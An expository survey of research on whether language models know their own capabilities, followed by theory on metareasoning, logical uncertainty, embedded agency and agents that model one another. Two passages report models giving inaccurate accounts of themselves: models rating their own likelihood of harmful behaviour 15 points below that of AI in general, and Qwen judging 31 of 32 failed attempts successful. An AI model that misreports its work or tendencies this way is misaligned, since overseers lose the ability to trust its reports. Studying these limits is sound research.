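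In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of succeeding at a task before attempting it. They measured the models' overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. Discrimination is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a random task it can solve than to a random task it can't, so guessing gives 0.5. A model that solves 80% of tasks and predicts 80% for every one has no overconfidence, but its discrimination is only 0.5.

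On 1,140 short Python tasks, every model was overconfident about its own success, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Larger and newer models generally did no better than others, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where both measures seemed to be improving. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating whether they would succeed.

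In another experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row. A correct program earned \$1, an incorrect one cost \$1, and the model could decline. It could solve half the tasks, and saw the results of the contracts it had accepted. If $a$ is the share of solvable contracts it accepts and $b$ the share of unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

$$\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Accepting every contract earns 0, and perfect self-knowledge earns 0.50. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, mainly because they accepted fewer. Their discrimination, or ability to tell solvable contracts from the others, barely improved. Suppose a model that accepts everything becomes stricter and now accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others. Its profit rises from 0 to 0.20 even if its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed. Declining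 half the contracts at random would still earn 0, so being stricter raises profit only if the model already has some discrimination.

Not all models learned this much. GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident and earned about nothing throughout, although its instructions stated that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. No model's average prediction fell to the true success rate of 50%.

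Barkan and colleagues also found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities. This seems to conflict with the slot-machine experiments, where models often failed to act on the information they had. However, each model gave its probability and its decision in the same short reply, so it may have chosen the probability to fit the decision. The contracts also required little knowledge of any particular model. For most models, the researchers drew the solvable tasks from those every tested model had solved and the unsolvable ones from those every model had failed, so a perfect judge of what is hard for language models in general would have earned the maximum.

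### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' estimates of their own success improve as the work proceeds, asking ten models for a new estimate after every action on 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. In four of the ten models, the estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

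In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 100 harder repairs and had separate runs of the same model estimate its chance of success at different stages. The last three columns of the table show how well these estimates distinguished successes from failures (discrimination).

| Model | Repairs solved | Predicted after reviewing the repair | Before the work | After review | After a search for bugs |
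|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's average estimate before the work began was even higher, at 99%. All three models were slightly worse at telling correct repairs from incorrect ones when they reviewed the finished repair than when they read only the problem beforehand. With only 100 repairs, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was. In one example, GPT's estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it saw a repair that was wrong.

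A drop in confidence can be just as uninformative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its repairs to 17% at three quarters. The drop was similar whether the repair later succeeded or failed. By the end, Claude was underconfident on average and could hardly tell its successes from its failures.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally, so a simple statistical correction would have helped more. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones. This suggests that the search found some real problems, but neither result was statistically significant.

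*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares two small models with a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The models estimated their chance of success from the task description alone. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The last column shows the score from always predicting the model's average success rate.

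| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

By this measure, all three models would have scored better by predicting their average success rate for every task, though that rate would have had to be known in advance. On a harder set of 89 tasks, their predictions fell by less than their success rates did, and their overconfidence rose by another two or three points.

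An agent's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it will succeed. On one task, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its low prediction was reasonable. But when it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it judged 31 of them successful. An agent that judges its own finished work this poorly would have trouble deciding what it had learned.

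Tmax solved 84% of the easier tasks at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 55.1% on a single try. Each attempt started afresh, so the difference is not a sign of learning. Even a model with a constant 1-in-32 chance of solving a task has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries.

### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

A model could predict its own success fairly well just from knowing what AI models find difficult. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) test for this by asking a model the same question about itself and about "capable AI agents in general". Their nine tests mostly cover behavioural tendencies, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and one covers how well a model answers questions in different subjects. The table shows how well various predictions correlated with the behaviour of twelve models.

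| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about the model itself brought no detectable advantage. However, when models predicted harmful behaviour from a description, their estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. More capable models did not have detectably better self-knowledge.

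These results are less informative about competence than about behaviour. In the test of ability, models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could add little. A general sense of difficulty may be good enough for deciding whether to accept a job, but it would not be enough for a model that has just received special training or is unusually weak at something other models do well.

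Few of these studies compare models with people. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 participants. The best model scored slightly higher than people overall, but most models scored well below them on tests of metacognition and self-awareness. One test measures how often a model correctly predicts whether it can solve a problem. A model that always predicts success would get a score equal to its accuracy on the problems, so the test partly measures problem-solving ability.

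### Forecasts of learning

All of these studies concern a model's current performance or behaviour. The contracts experiment comes closest to testing the capacity to learn, because some models revised their estimates after failing. But those models learned when to decline a task, and nobody asked them to predict how much their Python would improve with practice.

Researchers could test whether a model knows its capacity to learn by asking it to predict its success on several unfamiliar kinds of task, both now and after 20 practice problems with feedback, and then letting it practise. Suppose it correctly puts its present success at 30% on two kinds of task, and predicts that practice would raise this to 70% on the first and 35% on the second. If practice instead raises it to 40% on the first and 60% on the second, the model would have chosen the wrong task to practise, despite judging its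 present competence correctly. To find out whether a good forecast reflected self-knowledge, researchers could also ask the model how much AI agents in general would improve, as Blandfort and Pawar do for behaviour. Liu and van der Schaar propose an evaluation of how quickly an agent learns an unseen task, but researchers would also need the agent's forecast to judge whether it knew its learning capacity in advance.

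Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but did not broadly improve at predicting other kinds. The training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training.

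A separate system may make these forecasts better than the agent itself. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions of how they would act in new situations had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions about the same models, made from the same records, had a correlation of 0.28. This is evidence against the idea that an agent has to do all of its own metacognition, but the predictions were about behaviour, and nobody has yet made the same comparison for learning.

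## Reasoning about one's own computation

A forecast of learning is a prediction of how more experience would change an agent. An agent may also need to predict what it would gain by thinking longer about the experience it already has.

Suppose a driver has a map that gives the length of every road. The familiar route is worth 0.6. Another route consists of several hundred short stretches whose lengths the driver has never added up. It is worth 0.9 if the total is low and 0.1 if it is high, and the driver considers the two equally likely. The map already determines the total, so the driver is uncertain only because they haven't calculated it, and observing the roads further would not help.

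This uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply. Such an agent would know the total as soon as it saw the map. A bounded agent, with limited time and computing power, has to treat the total as uncertain in order to decide whether the addition is worth doing.

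### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in work from 1991, treated thinking as a kind of action with its own costs and benefits. Metareasoning is the choice of which computations to run on that basis. A computation $k$ is worth

$$\text{VOC}(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_k(a)\right] - \max_a Q(a) - c_k,$$

where $Q(a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of action $a$, $Q_k(a)$ is its estimate after the computation, and $c_k$ is the cost of the computation.

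Without doing the addition, the driver should take the familiar route, because its value of 0.6 is higher than the new route's average of 0.5. After the addition, the driver takes the new route if it is worth 0.9 and the familiar one otherwise, which gives 0.75 on average. The addition is therefore worth doing if the effort it takes is valued at less than 0.15. If the familiar route were worth 0.85, the same addition would be worth only 0.025, because switching to a new route worth 0.9 would improve the journey by only 0.05.

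The formula has the same form as the value of information, except that the result comes from the agent's own calculation. Computations can also be unreliable. Suppose the driver can do a rough sum that is right 80% of the time. If it comes out low, the new route is worth 0.74 on average and the driver takes it. If it comes out high, the driver takes the familiar route, worth 0.6. The rough sum is worth 0.07, before subtracting anything for the time and effort it takes. A sum that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a low result would raise the new route's value only to 0.58, and the driver would still take the familiar route.

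### Reasoning about reasoning

The driver needed a few multiplications to find the figure of 0.15, and these take time too. Working out first whether they were worth doing would have taken another calculation, which also takes time and raises the same question, and so on without end.

The problem is slight for the driver, because a few multiplications are much less work than several hundred additions, but it is serious in general. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, note that choosing computations perfectly is always at least as hard as the original problem and often harder.

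An agent can end the regress by using a fixed rule that takes little computation at some level, without evaluating whether to follow it. For example, it might evaluate each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Like the one-step heuristic for the value of information, this rule undervalues computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose the driver can do two of the 60% sums, and their errors are independent. Both come out low 26% of the time, and the new route is then worth 0.654. Together the two sums are worth 0.014, not counting the time they take, but a driver who considers them one at a time values each at zero and does neither.

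Another way to avoid the regress is to do the metareasoning in advance. A designer can reasonably spend a week on a rule for when to stop thinking if the agent will use it a million times, and evolution may have done something similar for people. Godara and Alemán point out that research on metareasoning usually describes the best solution without explaining how an agent arrives at it, whether through evolution, development or its own efforts. A rule made in advance suits only the kinds of problem it was tuned on. For example, a rule tuned where rough sums are right 80% of the time would waste effort where they are right 60% of the time.

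### When the environment is unknown too

Most earlier models of human metareasoning assume that a person knows how the environment works but not the best plan for it, like a driver who knows the roads but hasn't worked out the best route. Godara and Alemán drop this assumption in their meta-BAMDP framework, which adds computation to the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

The agent's situation now has three parts, $(s, b, \tilde b)$. As before, $s$ is the state of the environment and $b$ is the agent's belief about how the environment works. The new part, $\tilde b$, records the progress of the agent's planning. A physical action can change all three, while a computation changes only $\tilde b$ and carries a fixed penalty $c$. When the agent acts, it must take the action that looks best given its planning so far.

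For slot machines, $\tilde b$ is a partly drawn tree of possible futures. Each computation adds one action to the tree, along with its possible results. Where the tree ends, the agent assumes that it will learn nothing more and play the best-looking machine for all the remaining pulls. The best balance of thinking and acting satisfies

$$V(b,\tilde b)=\max\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[r+V(b',\tilde b)\right],\; \max_k\left[V(b,\tilde b_k)-c\right]\right\},$$

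where the first term is the value of pulling the machine that now looks best, and $\tilde b_k$ in the second is the tree after computation $k$.

Godara and Alemán study machines whose payout rates are all unknown, but the same calculation works for the earlier choice between a machine known to pay 60% of the time and a new one with a uniform prior, with four pulls left.

| Computations so far | Known machine | New machine first |
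|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Add the first pull of the new machine | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Add a second pull after a win | 2.4 | 2.433 |

With no planning, the agent values the new machine at four times 0.5. With the first computation, it finds that it could switch to the known machine after a loss, which makes the two options equal in value. With the second, it finds that it could also switch after a win followed by a loss, which makes the new machine better. If the agent settles ties in favour of the known machine, it needs both computations to change its choice, and together they raise its expected payoff by 0.033. They are therefore worth running only if each costs less than about 0.017. If each costs more, the agent should stay with the known machine, and to an observer it would seem to have no interest in exploring.

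Godara and Alemán report that their model reproduces several effects found in experiments on people exploring under mental strain. Their solutions are approximate because the number of partial trees grows exponentially. A full tree with room for 40 additions may have up to $2^{40}$ partial trees, about a trillion.

Godara and Alemán prove two theorems that reduce the search. According to one, an optimal agent never computes unless the result will change its next action. The agent will never reach most of the situations it could plan for, so it does better to wait and plan for those it does reach. This depends on thinking being as easy later as it is now. A driver who finds it hard to think at a busy junction, for example, has good reason to plan the whole journey before setting off. In the model, only pulls take up time, and they leave a version with realistic thinking time to others.

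The other theorem is that additional computation never lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value and never raises it above the Bayes-optimal value. In the table, the estimate for the new machine rises from 2.0 to its maximum of 2.433. The search can therefore ignore any action whose maximum is below another action's current estimate.

The model does not explain how an agent could know which computations to run. A real agent deciding whether to think needs beliefs about results it does not yet have. In the slot-machine problem, however, each addition to the tree has only one possible result, and the optimal policy is defined as though the agent knew all these results in advance. An agent that knew the second computation would make the new machine look better would not need to run it. The optimal policy is therefore better understood as a standard for judging a reasoner, or as a habit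 that a reasoner could acquire through practice.

### Agents that run programs to learn about them

Vanessa Kosoy proposes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that an agent could acquire such beliefs the way it learns about anything else. Besides taking its usual actions and receiving its usual observations, a metacognitive agent can run any program through an internal interface and see the output. It forms hypotheses about what programs output, tests them by running some, and uses what it learns to predict the outputs of others. For the driver, running a program would mean adding up a stretch of road. After adding up twenty routes, the driver might learn that hill routes are nearly always long, and then skip the addition for the next one.

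A hypothesis can also refer to a program without stating its output. "The world behaves as program $p$ computes" is a short statement, even if $p$ would take centuries to run. If the world is computable, an agent with such hypotheses can describe it exactly and is uncertain only about the results of computations. The problem of realizability then concerns mathematics rather than the outside world. No program can correctly answer all questions about programs, so the agent's hypotheses never include the full truth about computations. Kosoy therefore also considers infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can be true while leaving much undescribed.

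The change is useful because an agent can usually test a hypothesis about a program safely. If running most programs does no irreversible harm, as Kosoy assumes, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error. It could not learn about cliffs this way, because a fall can be fatal.

### Planning around traps

Kosoy has since sketched how a metacognitive agent might make planning easier in environments with traps. The agent needs a prior under which it can quickly compute the probability of each possible next observation after any history, including histories that never happened, and each of these calculations is a program it can run.

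A robot might have a handful of hypotheses about the layout of a building where some doors lock behind it forever. In all of them, the doors that lock are red, but the robot hasn't noticed this because the hypotheses are long lists of rooms. Considering every sequence of 20 choices between two doors would mean checking about a million sequences. Instead, the robot simulates a few hundred walks under its hypotheses, notices that only red doors trap it, and from then on uses only doors of other colours. It can explore those freely because it can always come back.

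The robot learned about its own hypotheses in simulation, where it could experiment without risk because walking through a simulated red door loses no reward. In the building, it must still balance exploring against exploiting, but now only among doors it considers safe. Kosoy calls the first level of learning metalearning and the second metacontrol. In the simplest version, the agent finishes metalearning before it acts. In a more realistic version, it does both at once and simulates from its current posterior. She hopes for an "opportunistic" guarantee, meaning that the agent can find and use any useful pattern of this kind that the posterior contains.

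This is consistent with the result that planning with traps is NP-hard, because the method would not help with sets of hypotheses that have no simple pattern. Even where there is a pattern, the policy may be only approximately Bayes-optimal, since the best policy might have been to risk one red door. Simulations can also miss rare dangers. If other doors trapped the robot in 1% of simulated walks, it would have a 99.3% chance of seeing this at least once in 500 walks, but if they trapped it in one walk in a million, it would almost certainly never see it. If the real building differs from all of the robot's hypotheses, a pattern in the hypotheses may not hold in the building.

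Kosoy presents the scheme as a sketch of a simplified model and says that an efficient metalearning algorithm "probably" exists under suitable assumptions. The strongest support for it comes from older theorems about how to learn automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states, such as a simple lift controller. A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can run the machine on inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample, an input for which its guess fails, after each wrong guess about how the machine works. The number of questions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. A metacognitive agent can choose its own inputs, but nobody gives it counterexamples. It could instead use its current guess to predict outputs until a prediction fails. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether Bayesian planning can work this way.

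### Recursive metalearning

A driver who learns that hill routes are long can use this to choose a route, and also to decide which routes to add up next. Kosoy has proposed a definition of agents that do this at every level. Each hypothesis about computations comes with a prior over more detailed versions of it, which describes how an agent that accepted the hypothesis would go on learning. An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

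1. It has a good enough bound on regret for its class of hypotheses, so that it learns any true hypothesis at a reasonable rate, and learns simple ones faster.
2. For each hypothesis in the class, the class also contains a "metahypothesis" that makes the hypothesis available for further learning. The metahypothesis may be more complex than the original, but only by a slowly growing function such as a polynomial.

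Kosoy constructs metahypotheses using statements of the form "the belief that this program computes is true". Such a statement is partly about itself, because it concerns the outputs of programs, including the one that computes the belief. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem ensures that some set of beliefs satisfies it.

The second condition makes the learning recursive. Without it, an agent might learn a fact about computations but never benefit from it when learning the next one, or the improved way of learning might be so complex to describe that the agent would take far too long to find it. This is only a definition, and Kosoy's sketch does not construct an agent that satisfies it.

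An agent like this could keep improving only if there were always more structure to discover. Kosoy tries to state this condition precisely as a property of mathematics, and finds that the obvious versions are too easy to satisfy. Adding a single fact, such as $2+2=4$, to any incomplete theory of computations lets it predict infinitely many more outputs, because there are infinitely many programs of the form "if $2+2=4$, output 0; otherwise do something else". But this doesn't uncover any interesting structure. Her final version requires that every true hypothesis have a true refinement that one could not reach by adding any finite number of observed outputs. She thinks mathematics very probably has this property but has not proved it.

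Kosoy's framework also needs a realistic standard for measuring regret, so Kosoy compares the agent with policies that, like the agent, can run programs and see their outputs. No feasible agent could match a policy that already knows the output of every program, which in the driver's case earns 0.75 on average without doing any arithmetic. If the comparison were with policies that may not run programs, the standard would be only 0.6, and an agent could meet it without learning anything about computations.

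### The comparison with logical induction

The best-known treatment of logical uncertainty is logical induction, an algorithm by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that logical induction may prove useful for metacognitive agents but is insufficient.

The main difference is that logical induction guarantees good beliefs, while Kosoy wants guarantees about how well the agent achieves its goals in the outside world. A logical inductor also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems regardless of what it needs to know, whereas a metacognitive agent chooses which programs to run and can begin with the ones that matter for its next decision.

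Kosoy adds that the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the agent must wait, and that the theory doesn't cover how much computation the algorithm uses. A logical inductor also doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns, which is the purpose of recursive metalearning.

These are fair criticisms of logical induction as a design for an agent, but logical induction is a finished algorithm with a proven guarantee, while the metacognitive agent is still a research proposal. Such an agent would be better on each of these points if someone could build one and prove the desired bounds.

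### The agent as part of its world

So far, the agent's computations have been treated as separate from the environment, but a real agent runs on a physical machine in the world it is trying to predict. In 2019, the theorists Abram Demski and Garrabrant informally described the resulting problems under the name embedded agency.

AIXI is not embedded in its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating the player. Nothing that happens in the environment can alter AIXI's policy. An agent that believed this about itself would see no danger in dropping a weight on its own computer, unless it had already learned to expect an effect on its rewards.

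The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities for what it will observe if it takes certain actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, whose hypotheses each give probabilities for the whole sequence of actions and observations. People had generally assumed that this variant would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

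Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own decisions as evidence about the world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the food is on the left and agents like this one go left 90% of the time. In the other, the food is on the right and they go right 90% of the time. When joint AIXI decides to go left, it raises its probability that the food is on the left from 50% to 90%. If it decided to go right, it would become equally confident that the food is on the right. It therefore expects to find food 90% of the time whichever way it goes. If nothing really connects its choice with the food's location, it will find food only half the time.

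In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that action. An agent using causal decision theory considers only the action's effects, as ordinary AIXI does.

### What joint AIXI can learn

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never converges to predicting that the reward will equal the action, although a person would see this at once. The total probability the model assigns to the observed rewards falls towards zero.

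Joint AIXI's total prediction loss on the bad sequences grows without limit, while ordinary AIXI's stays below a fixed limit, as it does for any Bayesian predictor whose prior includes the true rule. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI's model cannot always match the ordinary mixture to within a constant factor. They conjecture that joint AIXI also sometimes predicts much better than ordinary AIXI.

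The probabilities in these models can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. For example, a model might give 0.45 to the next symbol being 1, 0.05 to its being 0 and 0.5 to there being no next symbol. Rescaling the first two to add up to 1 turns them into 0.9 and 0.1. With rescaling at every step, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. This follows from the theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on sequences in which only some of the bits follow a rule. The same work shows that prediction can fail without rescaling. Whether the result extends to environments with randomness is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

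The negative result is limited because its proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because AIXI's own behaviour is not among its hypotheses, so theorists can guarantee little about that behaviour. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, but nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

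Other designs avoid this difficulty by making the agent's behaviour one of its hypotheses. Reflective AIXI does this with reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter favour it, partly because an algorithm can approximate it increasingly well the longer it runs. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its prediction of what it would do after that. With ten possible actions and six steps left, it would compare ten actions instead of a million plans, counting only plans that ignore observations. The approach assumes that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers possible for itself.

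None of these agents has to decide how long to think. Wyeth and Hutter say the serious limitation of reflective AIXI is that it needs unlimited computing power, and that it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring came closest to modelling a physical agent. Their agent is only a collection of bits inside the computation that runs its universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model may capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

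### Agents that predict one another

An agent that shares its world with other learners has a practical reason to model itself, because to predict them it has to predict what they expect of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents. Each agent's hypotheses are "universes" that include both the agent and its surroundings, so it has to learn about its own behaviour in the same way as it learns about everything else.

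If the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, even when the other agents keep learning and changing. Such a prior is hard to construct. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. The first agent's best policy may be missing from the second's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. This process may never end, so the lists must contain from the start the policies that agents with those lists would choose.

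Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, which they call the Reflective Universal Inductor. It can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and it also covers every computable universe. It is an alternative to reflective oracles, which Kosoy objects to because all the agents must share the same oracle. The same objection may apply to the inductor. The agents are theoretical ideals, like AIXI.

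Because these agents treat their own choices as evidence, they can cooperate where standard game theory predicts they won't. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, since it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy, an evidential reasoner expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If the other player instead makes the same choice with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $5-4q$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

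Agents may resemble one another because they have a common origin, as AI systems built from the same base model do, or because they have found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always leads an agent to expect some connection between its own policy and its environment. Two different agents that each take 1,000 bits to describe take about 2,000 bits together, but an agent and its copy take little more than 1,000. The prior therefore greatly favours universes in which other agents are similar to the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues take this as support for evidential reasoning. An agent with this prior may also start out expecting more similarity than there is, and have to learn otherwise.

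Whether an agent corrects a false belief about how its choices relate to others' depends on which actions it tries. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about this relationship. Like AIXI, these agents may never correct a false belief about actions they don't take, so an agent that cooperates because it believes its partner would copy any defection never finds out whether that is true. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.
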